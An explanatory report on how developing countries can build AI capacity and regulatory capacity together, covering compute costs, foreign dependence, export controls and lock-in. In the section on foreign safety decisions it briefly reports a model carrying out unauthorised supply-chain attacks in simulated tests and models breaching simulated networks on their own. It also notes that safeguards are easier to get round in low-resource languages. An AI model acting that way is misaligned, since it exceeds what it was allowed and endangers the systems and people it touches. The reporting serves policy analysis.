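# How developing countries can build AI capacity and AI regulation at the same time

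## What does it mean to build AI and the means to regulate it at the same time?

AI capacity is a country's ability to choose AI systems, run them, fit them to local needs and, in a few cases, build them. Regulatory capacity is the legal powers, money, staff, technical tools and independence a regulator needs to put its rules into effect. Developing countries, meaning low- and middle-income ones and small island states with similar limits of scale, mostly have to acquire both together. Low- and middle-income countries alone have 6.8 billion people, according to the World Bank's World Development Report for 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, control the most advanced systems.

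A health ministry might, for example, buy a chatbot that a local firm has built on a foreign company's model to answer pregnant women's questions by text message. This is a realistic example. In Kenya, researchers tested PROMPTS, a chatbot for mothers, in a randomised trial across 40 health facilities, and the World Bank reports that women with access to it knew more and sought care more often for themselves and their children.

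The ministry needs electricity and a phone signal where the women live, and computing power somewhere to run the chatbot. It needs staff who can adapt the system by loading the national treatment guidelines, check its answers in each local language, and notice when it gives advice that suits a different country. It also needs an authority, preferably outside the ministry, that can test the chatbot before launch, investigate when a woman is harmed after following its advice, and order the ministry to switch it off.

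Faults in such a system are easy to miss. The World Bank notes that a medical AI tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned its norms from high-income countries' data. Each extra test looks prudent to the clinician, and the problem appears only when someone compares the recommendations with local practice. The ministry will have to make that comparison itself, because little published research tests these tools in low-resource settings. A review for the World Development Report counted 9,762 studies of AI-based digital health interventions. Only 57 tested tools for frontline care with real patients and providers in low-resource settings, and 17 gave causal evidence of an effect on health, quality of care or efficiency.

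### From the data centre to the clinic

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. To build one, a company first needs compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips and their data centres. The chips are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and engineers measure their use in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. The company runs a very large amount of text, code and images through these chips, and the training process adjusts billions of numerical values in the model, called weights, until the model predicts that material well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

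The company then loads the finished model onto its own servers or a cloud provider's. Running the model to get an answer is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but every question adds to the cost. Most customers use the model without holding a copy of it. Their software sends text to the company's servers through an application programming interface, a connection that lets one program use another over a network, and they pay by the amount of text. At the end of this chain, the ministry's local supplier writes the instructions that steer the model, connects it to the national guidelines and links it to a text-message service.

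Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable machines can download these open-weight models, run them locally and fine-tune them, or train them further, for a particular task, language or place. Examples include Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek.

Governments have very little control over the early stages of AI development in other countries. The United States has about three quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to *AI explained*, UN News' summary of the July 2026 report by the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Many developing countries depend on technologies that they cannot "build, inspect, audit or adapt", according to the summary. Some of the work that goes into training is done in these countries. In 2023, Kenyan gig workers labelled data for frontier models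 for as little as $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, when the statutory minimum was about $1.20, according to the World Bank. Kenya can regulate that work, but doing so does not let it inspect the resulting model.

A government has more control over an AI product the closer the product gets to its users. A data protection authority can set conditions on sending patients' records to servers abroad. A ministry can write its contract so that it keeps its data and can change supplier, as the World Bank advises. Changing supplier works only if systems are interoperable, meaning they are designed so that the ministry can replace one supplier's model or cloud with another's without a rebuild. Ordinary law already applies at the point of use, and authorities can block a use or a product without access to the model's weights. Senegal's data protection commission blocked the use of facial recognition to monitor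 employees. The Philippine government temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexually explicit AI-generated content, until stronger safeguards were in place.

They are blunt, though, because switching off the maternal health chatbot also cuts off the women it was helping. A narrower remedy, such as correcting its advice on bleeding in one language, depends on evaluation, which is structured testing of what a system can do, how well it works and how it fails. A regulator can save effort through regulatory reliance, which means using another authority's assessment while still making its own decision. But an assessment in English may reveal little about how a system performs in a low-resource language (one with little digital text or speech for training and testing AI), and the foreign authority would have had no particular reason to test that language. The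 UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises a brief that the UN panel issued in November 2026, reports substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. In some low-resource languages, users can also get round a model's safety protections more easily.

### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank identifies three ways to benefit from AI. A country can adopt existing tools, adapt AI to local conditions, or advance the technology by building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them. Each requires more money, skill and infrastructure than the one before.

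Adopting AI is nearly free for an office worker with a smartphone. For many others, the main obstacles are ones that development ministries already know. In rural Sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, 32 per cent of schools had no regular electricity and 68 per cent had no consistent internet access, according to the World Bank. Across the region, 89 per cent of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. A chatbot that works by voice call on a basic phone avoids some of these obstacles.

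Imported tools also tend to work less well in a new country. A British model for triaging suspected COVID-19 patients did much worse on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. A system that screens for a diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took because the light in their clinics differed from the light in its training images. Because of cases like these, the World Bank's main advice is to adapt tools to local conditions.

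Adaptation can be as simple as connecting a commercial model to local documents. It takes more effort to fine-tune an open-weight model or build a small one that runs offline on a phone. All of these require some compute, data in local languages, and people who know both the software and the problem. In Ghana, pupils who used the text-message mathematics tutor Rori for two half-hour sessions a week gained nearly a year's worth of learning over eight months, at a cost of about five dollars each. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that, according to the UN panel's November brief, developers can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. The panel found that data and its governance have the highest reuse value of any layer and currently attract the least investment.

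The World Bank concludes that few countries can compete to advance AI at the frontier. The largest American cloud and AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. But the Bank uses "advance" a little loosely, and also applies it to models such as India's Sarvam and InkubaLM, which the African company Lelapa AI trained from scratch in five African languages. A country can train a modest model of its own without being near the frontier, and for many purposes such a model may be more useful.

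The World Bank gives regulators much the same advice whichever route a country takes: to begin with voluntary industry standards, use existing laws against present harms, write new rules that can change, and keep them compatible with other countries' rules. But the routes differ more than this advice suggests. When a ministry adopts a finished foreign product, the company that knows most about it may have no office, staff or assets in the country. A regulator can more easily question, inspect and fine a local firm that adapts a model. It also has more to check, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, including what it refuses to do, and the original developer's tests are then not enough to show that the adapted model is safe.

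### Three needs, one budget

A developing country has to pay for compute, skilled people and regulators, usually out of the same small budget. Building AI and regulating it also require many of the same people. An engineer who can fine-tune the ministry's chatbot is one of the few who could test it for the regulator, and banks, telecoms companies and foreign employers want to hire that engineer too.

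The needs depend on each other, so a government can't just rank them and buy the most urgent one first. A cluster of GPUs sits idle without engineers, and engineers without compute have little to work on and good reason to leave. A regulator that lacks both can do little more than read the supplier's paperwork. The dependence starts with basics such as reliable software. According to the World Bank, improving the reliability of a mobile app for community health workers in Mali more than doubled the chance that they completed their minimum number of home visits. In the Bank's surveys, regulators in low-income countries name inadequate budgets as a barrier much more often than regulators in rich countries.

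Money alone does not ensure that governments assess the risks of AI systems before deploying them. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) cites figures from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. Of these members, 83 per cent have bodies responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before deployment.

New technologies are also reaching developing countries sooner. The World Bank estimates that lower-income countries took up the steam engine widely about 80 years after high-income countries began using it. The lag fell to 40 years for electricity and to 20 for computers and the internet. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than 70 per cent of its traffic came from the United States. Within six months, middle-income countries accounted for half.

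The comparison somewhat favours ChatGPT, because steam engines and power lines had to be shipped, installed and maintained, whereas a chatbot reaches people over existing phones and networks. Visiting a website is also a limited form of adoption, and middle-income countries' half of the traffic is still less than their share of the world's population. But even limited adoption creates a problem for regulators. A nurse can type a patient's symptoms into a free chatbot without a purchase order or a licence, and the ministry may never hear about it. About a fifth of the small formal firms in the World Bank's survey of India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand already used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States.

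Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said AI capabilities are outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", in a statement carried in July by Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also warned that by the time the evidence for a policy is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

"At the same time" means that as a government extends the use of AI in clinics, courts or welfare offices, somebody's ability to check that use grows at roughly the same pace. This can be a modest demand, since it does not require a national supercomputer and a comprehensive AI law in the same budget year. Whether rules should come before an industry exists is a separate dispute.

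### How far AI has spread, and where

About 6.3 billion people, 76 per cent of the world, use the internet in 2026, and 2 billion remain offline, according to the ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies. *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same data, shows that internet use differs greatly by income. AI use follows the same pattern.

| | High-income countries | Low-income countries | Source |
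|---|---|---|---|
| People using the internet, 2026 | 93% | 32% | 王 |
| People who own a mobile phone (aged 10 and over) | over 95% | 57% | 王 |
| Population within 5G coverage | 86% | 4% | 王 |
| Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT, April 2025 | nearly 25% | 0.7% | World Bank |

In that last row, middle-income countries were much closer to the lowest figure than to the highest, at 5.8 per cent for the upper-middle group and 4.7 per cent for the lower-middle one. Newer figures look less stark, with Boechat reporting that 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI between April and June 2026, against 16.2 per cent in the Global South. The two sets of figures can't show a trend, because the first covers ChatGPT use among internet users and the second covers use of any generative AI among working-age people. The Global South average also hides how low use is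 in the poorest countries. Multiplying the low-income rates for internet and ChatGPT use, which are about a year apart, suggests that about two people in a thousand in those countries were using ChatGPT, compared with nearly one in four in rich countries.

Countries in the same income group can also differ widely. India and Kenya are both lower-middle-income, but India can attempt all three routes. It subsidises compute for start-ups and researchers, has companies training their own models, and, by the World Bank's count, has put more than 1.3 million officials through AI-related courses. Kenya's strength is in applications. Its judiciary uses an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators. But when researchers gave Kenyan small businesses an AI adviser on WhatsApp, only those already doing well benefited.

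Rwanda is one of the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable states. It was the only one of the 25 countries classed as low-income by the World Bank to have published a national AI strategy by June 2026, when more than 80 countries worldwide had done so. Rwanda still has to find the staff and money to carry out its strategy.

Barbados, which co-hosted an AI safety summit with the UN in Bridgetown in November 2026, is a high-income country by the usual measure, but it is small. With fewer than 300,000 people, it cannot spread the fixed cost of a testing team or a specialist regulator over many users, however well connected they are. A United Nations report on financing sorts countries into tiers by AI maturity, which is one way to plan for differences between them. But a small state can be quite mature in its use of AI and still have only a handful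 of people able to examine the technology.

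## What does a country risk by depending on frontier AI made abroad?

A ministry that runs a public service on a foreign frontier model can lose access to it at short notice. If it keeps the model, it may later find that leaving costs more than staying, and it has to accept safety decisions made in another country. Countries also risk attack by people or AI agents using frontier models, whether or not they have bought one themselves.

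### Losing access

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities.

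Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that it did this late on a Friday, and a ministry abroad would probably have learned of it when its own service failed. On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, which left out foreign banks and ministries. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation.

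The damage was limited because, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted, Anthropic kept its other models online, including Claude Opus 4.8. A health ministry whose chatbot could switch to an older model would have kept the service running, with some loss of quality.

The precedent of treating remote access as an export may matter more than the interruption. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not clearly have that power in June. Many developing countries reach frontier models only through a network connection, so if using that connection counts as an export, the US government can cut off their access without stopping any shipments.

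An AI company can also choose to leave a country. The World Bank considers it credible that a company would do so over unwelcome regulation, even if it has not threatened to. A company loses less by leaving a smaller market.

Controls on chips are older and better established. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes the version that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government fears that buyers there will pass them on. The rule also restores licensing for countries on three older control lists, one of which covers countries under a US arms embargo. It scraps most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted the world into licensing tiers. The Trump administration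 had declined to enforce that rule since May 2025. A data centre needs new chips every few years, and a finance ministry planning one has seen the rules change three times in under two years.

Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exclusion from the new licences, provided the exporter reports the sale. This makes it easier for an American cloud company to equip a data centre in Jakarta than for an Indonesian one, which pushes Indonesia towards renting computing power.

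The rule also covers who uses the chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips at their published speed. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the official announcement, says the aim is to stop anyone from using third-country data centres to get round limits on shipments. But the restriction still applies after the chips are delivered, so a national data centre that later rents spare capacity to a Chinese customer, perhaps to cover its electricity bill, could need American permission.

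### Supplier packages and lock-in

The US government also promotes AI exports through its American AI Exports Program, which began with an executive order in July 2025 and sells "full-stack" packages of hardware, software and services. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Stan reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) that the consortia get priority when the government reviews their exports. ("SI", for super intelligence, is now the US government's term for AI.) The department planned to start taking applications for specific foreign sales on 30 November, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

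The programme is thus a way for American companies to sell, and any federal help is conditional (EconoTimes, *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen*, 2026). In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration in June to use it as economic statecraft rather than approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If it becomes a list of ordinary commercial deals, countries that can already pay will benefit most.

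Under the Digital Silk Road, launched in 2015, China aims to build 5G networks, undersea cables, data centres, AI laboratories and smart cities in developing countries. The World Bank notes that both China and the United States use finance and market access to promote their technology. The parties to Chinese infrastructure deals seldom publish the contracts, so a government comparing a Chinese offer with an American one has few examples of prices or exit terms to consult.

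A country can also use open-weight models, which it can download without negotiating with anyone, mostly under licences that allow commercial use and modification. These models are not far behind the frontier. The Decoder reported that in one simulated network attack that the UK's AI Security Institute uses as a test, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, and open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months. A standard test run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hacking ability is a poor guide to how well a model gives medical advice, but a seven-month lag would hardly matter for a chatbot that answers common questions about pregnancy.

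Nobody can take back a model that is already on a ministry's own servers, but the developer can keep its next model closed. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

Lock-in usually builds up after a ministry signs the contract. Its engineers write instructions tailored to one model, move patient records into the supplier's cloud, connect its security and billing systems, and train staff on its screens. A year or two later, changing supplier means redoing all of this and testing the service again in every language. The supplier can then raise its price or retire the version that the ministry tested, and staying may still be cheaper than switching. A full-stack package locks the ministry into the supplier's chips, cloud and model together. Most developing countries must also pay in a foreign currency, so a devaluation raises their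 costs even if the supplier's price stays the same.

Dependence on another country can limit a government's choices even before that country demands anything. The World Bank compares the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, to an earlier treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. Governments close to the European Union tended to ratify the protocol early, while those close to the United States held back or never supported it. Similarly, Pax Silica's signatories, which include India and the Philippines, tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade. The Bank acknowledges that they may also simply have wanted the investment.

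### Safety decisions made elsewhere

A developer's decisions about what its model will refuse to do generally apply wherever it sells the model. OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own cyber "jailbreak" tests, which use prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. The company also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk.

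These rules make attacks on a ministry harder, but they can also hinder its own security work. When a national cyber-response team tests the government's tax system for weaknesses, its requests look much like an attacker's, and the company decides whether they come from one. A team in a large, rich market can expect someone at the company to hear its complaint, but a team in a small state may have only a support form.

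OpenAI also defines what counts as dangerous. Under its rules, a model is at the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It stepped up testing of its safeguards, and other countries had to accept its judgement.

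The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports tests of the model before its public release. In these simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Britain had these results from its own institute, but most governments could learn of them only from the published report.

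The US government has influence over AI developers that other governments lack. On the day it partly eased its order on Mythos 5, another American developer announced that it had previewed its next models to officials and, at their request, was releasing them first to a small group of trusted partners. American officials have reason to weigh risks to American hospitals and power grids, but nobody in that process is responsible for assessing how a delay or a release would affect a bank in Dhaka, or whether the safeguards work in Bengali.

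### Attackers with the same models

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a much better protected network. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run without human help, although the network had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

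For the test, the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A criminal would find it harder to attack a well-run bank with the public version. But a small ministry may also have no security team watching its network, which makes the test more realistic for it. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

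Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own systems first, if they have access. In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Even rich countries felt excluded. Several European officials were pressing their American counterparts to share information when G7 finance chiefs met that month, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*.

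In India, the payment companies One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs all sought places in the next round. One97's chief executive, Vijay Shekhar Sharma, said Anthropic had asked what the company would do with the model. Panchbhai reported in *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand* that Anthropic then widened the programme to 150 more organisations in 15 countries, including India. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is sensible if places are scarce, but it works against small countries, because even an attack that disabled every bank in Barbados would affect fewer than 300,000 people.

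A country outside the programme still benefits when a partner repairs widely used software, as long as someone in the country installs the repair. Software that a contractor wrote for one national tax office doesn't get this help, because no partner has a reason to examine it. The number of recorded software flaws has risen in 2026, so even a diligent office has more repairs to install. There are few public figures on how quickly banks and ministries in developing countries install repairs. A central bank could begin by requiring the banks it supervises to report how long they take.

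A head start for defenders probably lasts only months. If open-weight models keep trailing the frontier by about seven months, attackers will soon have models of similar ability that they can run without any company monitoring them. The AI Security Institute cautions that its comparison of open and frontier models does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps. But it estimated the lag at 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap has narrowed.

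### Building at home or buying from several countries

Some governments respond by pursuing AI sovereignty, or domestic control of the main layers of AI. They subsidise national data centres and local models, require companies to keep data in the country, and in a few cases try to make chips. The World Bank accepts that this is rational for a country that wants to depend less on others, but warns that it can become a "development trap". A national data centre still needs foreign hardware and software. Keeping data in the country offers only partial protection if a foreign company runs the servers, because the company's home country may still be able to obtain the data under its own law, for example in a serious criminal investigation. A government that has staked its reputation on a data centre also cannot move the project elsewhere when residents object, as they have in Johor, Malaysia,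 the fastest-growing data-centre hub in Southeast Asia.

The Bank argues more broadly that fragmentation makes AI more expensive. Making chips, training models and building applications all cost less per user in a larger market. If every country builds its own version, each spreads the fixed costs over fewer users and pays more, which takes money from health and education. Each additional country that splits off also raises the cost of building for the rest, while the American and Chinese incumbents keep selling to all of them. The Bank calls this a "fragmentation doom loop".

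The argument is convincing for chip factories and frontier models. It is weaker for a modest public data centre, because the owner buys the same chips as everyone else and so adds to the manufacturer's scale. A better objection to such a centre is its cost, especially if the machines stand idle for much of the day.

As a middle path, the Bank recommends that a government buy from several suppliers within each layer, require interoperability, use open-weight models where it can, and negotiate alongside like-minded countries. It warns that a different strategy, taking chips from one country and cloud services from another, can leave a government with incompatible parts and conflicting foreign rules to obey.

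The payment systems UPI in India and Pix in Brazil show how interoperability can make it easier to switch providers. Each sets common rules for instant transfers, so a customer of one bank can pay a customer of another from any participating app. Private companies compete to provide the apps, and in India much of the traffic goes through Google Pay and Walmart-backed PhonePe. If one of them raised its charges or left, its customers could install another app and keep their bank accounts. The public side controls the rules and the central system, and does not need to own the apps or banks.

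AI is harder to arrange this way. A payment instruction means the same thing in every app, but two AI models can give a pregnant woman different answers to the same question, so a ministry that changes models has to test the service again even if the software connects perfectly. Brazil's central bank could also require large banks to join Pix, but no developing country has that power over a frontier developer. Even for payments, ICLE, an American law-and-economics research centre, warns against treating UPI and Pix as templates for every country.

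Buying from several suppliers protects a country against one company's price rise or bankruptcy, but much less against a decision in Washington, since the suppliers may all be American. In late June 2026, two leading American developers were both limiting their newest models to selected partners, and perfect interoperability would not have given a foreign ministry access to either company's model. A Chinese open-weight model would have kept most ordinary services running, but it would have been a poor substitute where a bank needed the strongest available model to search its own systems for flaws.

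If the US government refuses a licence for new chips, a national data centre can keep running open-weight models on the chips it already has. But the country cannot expand its computing capacity, and falls behind as the machines age or break. Domestic compute therefore protects a country well against a sudden cut-off, but poorly against one that lasts for years.

Neither response has to cover every service. A ministry can use the best commercial model it can get, under a contract that lets it leave, and keep an open-weight model ready on servers that it or a trusted local company controls. It can keep this fallback only for services that cannot stop, such as emergency health lines. The fallback is far cheaper than a national AI stack, but it only works if someone tests it regularly.

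A small trial of something between the two is under way. In August 2026 the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the DFINITY Foundation, a Swiss organisation that develops decentralised cloud technology, announced pilots of AI-powered public services that do not rely solely on American cloud providers. *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants* (Sabin, 2026) reports that UNDP planned to choose five countries within about a month, probably across Latin America, Africa and Asia. Each government proposes its own problem to work on. One possible project would use AI to analyse medical scans from about 200,000 patients while the government keeps control of the data. Pakistan already has several applications running on DFINITY's tools.

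DFINITY's founder, Dominic Williams, argues that a country would grind to a halt if someone could "flick a kill switch" on its cloud and its AI. He has a product to promote, but the events of June make the worry reasonable. The pilots mainly address where data and software are hosted. A hospital that stores its scans domestically but sends questions about them to a foreign model can still lose access to that model, and a government that moves to DFINITY's technology takes on a new foreign supplier. UNDP plans to judge the pilots on factors that include cost, ease of use and whether officials think the technology is worth expanding. It could also disconnect the foreign supplier for a day to see which services still work.

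## How much computing power does a country need, and what does it cost?

A developing country needs at most a few hundred GPUs of its own for most of what it is likely to want from AI, and some uses require none. Training a modest national model takes about a thousand GPUs for a few weeks, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands for months. The cost per useful GPU-hour depends heavily on how much of the time the owner can keep the chips in use.

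### From a phone to the frontier

A model's size determines how much memory it needs. A small model with 3 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 1.5 gigabytes and fits on many smartphones. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* uses the term "small AI" for tools that run on everyday devices with little digital infrastructure. Some of these tools already help doctors analyse health data. A small model holds less information than a large one, so it suits narrow jobs such as sorting messages or answering questions from a fixed set of guidelines. The larger of the two models from the Indian company Sarvam has 105 billion weights. Even at one byte each, they take up 105 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100.

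Training time depends on the amount of text as well. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of one. In practice an H100 does about 400 trillion useful operations a second, some 40 per cent of its published speed. This gives a rough formula:

GPU-hours = (6 × weights × tokens) / (400 trillion × 3,600)

Answering a question takes only about two operations per weight for each token. A short answer from a model with 70 billion weights needs roughly one second of one GPU's time, but a model that reasons at length first can need a hundred times as much.

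The estimates below use these rules and a price of $2.20 per GPU-hour. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026), a study of computing in Africa, gives this as the low end of H100 rental prices in September 2025.

| Workload | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on a phone or laptop | None in a data centre | None |
| Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on a billion tokens | About 33 per run | About $73 |
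| 10,000 short answers a day through a foreign service | About 1,000 a year, on the supplier's machines | About $2,200 a year, before the supplier's margin |
| Open-weight model on a dedicated server with eight GPUs | About 70,000 a year | About $154,000 a year |
| Training a national model with 30 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens | About 375,000 | About $825,000 |
| Training Llama 3 405B, a leading open-weight model of 2024 | About 31 million, by Meta's own count | About $68 million |

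Over a year, running a model costs more than fine-tuning it. People often assume the opposite because a single fine-tuning job needs more memory and works the chips harder. But that job ends after a day or two, while the server has to stay on day and night to answer questions. A ministry that budgets only for fine-tuning will leave out most of its compute bill.

The training figures cover one successful run. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on the official training run for its V3 model, or 2.8 million GPU-hours at about $2 an hour. Manouan and colleagues note that this excludes the company's earlier experiments, hardware and data, so the full cost was probably far higher. A national team with less experience should expect more failed runs.

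At the frontier, costs grow faster than model size. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that developers get the best results from a given amount of compute by increasing the number of weights and the amount of training text at equal rates. Doubling the size of a model therefore means doubling its training text too, which takes four times the compute. Efficiency gains lower costs for developers behind the frontier. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) observes that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen, even as compute use at the frontier has kept rising exponentially. A country that waits a year or two can usually get the same capability for less, but waiting does not bring it closer to the frontier.

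### What it costs to adapt a model

Suppose a team wants the maternal health chatbot to work well in a local language. The team fine-tunes an open-weight model with 8 billion weights on a billion tokens. One run takes 33 GPU-hours, so a dozen attempts take about 400 GPU-hours and cost $880.

The team also needs native speakers to write and check examples of good answers. If each example takes ten minutes, 20,000 of them would take more than 3,300 hours. At an assumed $5 an hour, they would cost about $16,700, 19 times as much as the compute. The billion tokens may be even harder to find, since many low-resource languages have far less digital text than that. The team could use less text, or record and transcribe speech, which costs more.

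Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and partners across Latin America released a larger adaptation, Latam-GPT, in February 2026. They made it by training Meta's open-weight Llama further on text from the region. The reported budget was about $550,000, which would buy at most 250,000 GPU-hours at $2.20 each. That is less than 1 per cent of the GPU-hours used to train Llama 3 405B.

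These sums help to explain the UN scientific panel's advice in November 2026. Like the World Bank, the panel found that countries can use, adapt or build AI. It said the choice should depend on the problem, the resources available and national priorities, according to Xinhua, and it regarded narrow systems for specific tasks as a legitimate way to build local expertise. The example also shows why the panel saw so much reuse value in data, where investment is scarcest. The 20,000 questions and answers can train next year's model as well as this year's. If the team holds some back from training, it can also use those to test a foreign model before the ministry buys it. The panel recommends evaluation sets made with native speakers for this purpose, according to UNIN, the UN Innovation Network.

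Data is particularly scarce in Africa. According to Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026), panellists at a February 2026 session said that less than 2 per cent of the world's datasets represent Sub-Saharan Africa. Counting datasets is a crude measure, because one large collection of speech can be more useful than a hundred small ones.

### What an hour on a local chip costs

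A government that wants its own cluster pays for much more than chips. It may have to pay import duty on the equipment unless its customs service agrees to waive it. It needs a building, a power connection, cooling, fast links between the chips, a good internet connection and engineers on call. In Sub-Saharan Africa it also needs backup power. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) put the average there at 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. Without backup, a blackout stops a training run and destroys any work since the last save.

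The useful measure is the cost of an hour that somebody actually uses:

Cost per useful GPU-hour = (yearly capital repayment + yearly running cost) / (8,760 × share of hours used)

Two announced projects suggest that the capital cost might be roughly $60,000 to $80,000 per GPU. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, estimated $720 million for up to 12,000 GPUs in several African countries, or $60,000 each. According to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race*, Yotta plans to spend $7.5 billion on 95,000 GPUs in Delhi, India. That is about $79,000 each. Both figures presumably include some of the building and power supply.

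Repaying a $60,000 loan in equal instalments over five years costs $13,860 a year at 5 per cent interest and $17,900 a year at 15 per cent.

Running costs depend on local conditions, so these figures are assumptions for a cluster of 100 GPUs. Each GPU draws about 1.9 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, which costs $2,500 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Five engineers earning $20,000 a year each add $1,000 per GPU. The network, repairs and insurance add another $1,500, for a total of $5,000 per GPU a year.

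| Share of hours used | 5% interest | 15% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $7.18 | $8.71 |
| 80% | $2.69 | $3.27 |

Renting an H100 at $2.20 an hour is cheaper in every case. At 30 per cent use, the local cluster costs three to four times as much. The comparison is somewhat biased towards renting, because $60,000 may buy a newer and faster chip than an H100. If the government put older chips in an existing building for $35,000 each, an hour at 80 per cent use would cost $1.87 with interest at 5 per cent and $2.20 with interest at 15 per cent. At 30 per cent use, it would still cost $5 or more.

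Borrowing at 15 per cent instead of 5 adds about $4,000 a year to the cost of each $60,000 GPU, which is more than its electricity bill. Cheap hydropower therefore can't make up for expensive loans. Import duty has a smaller effect. At 15 per cent interest, a 10 per cent tariff on $40,000 of equipment adds 17 cents to the cost of each useful hour if the GPU is in use 80 per cent of the time, or 45 cents if it is in use 30 per cent of the time. Running the cluster on diesel for a tenth of the year, at 45 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds another $500 a year per GPU.

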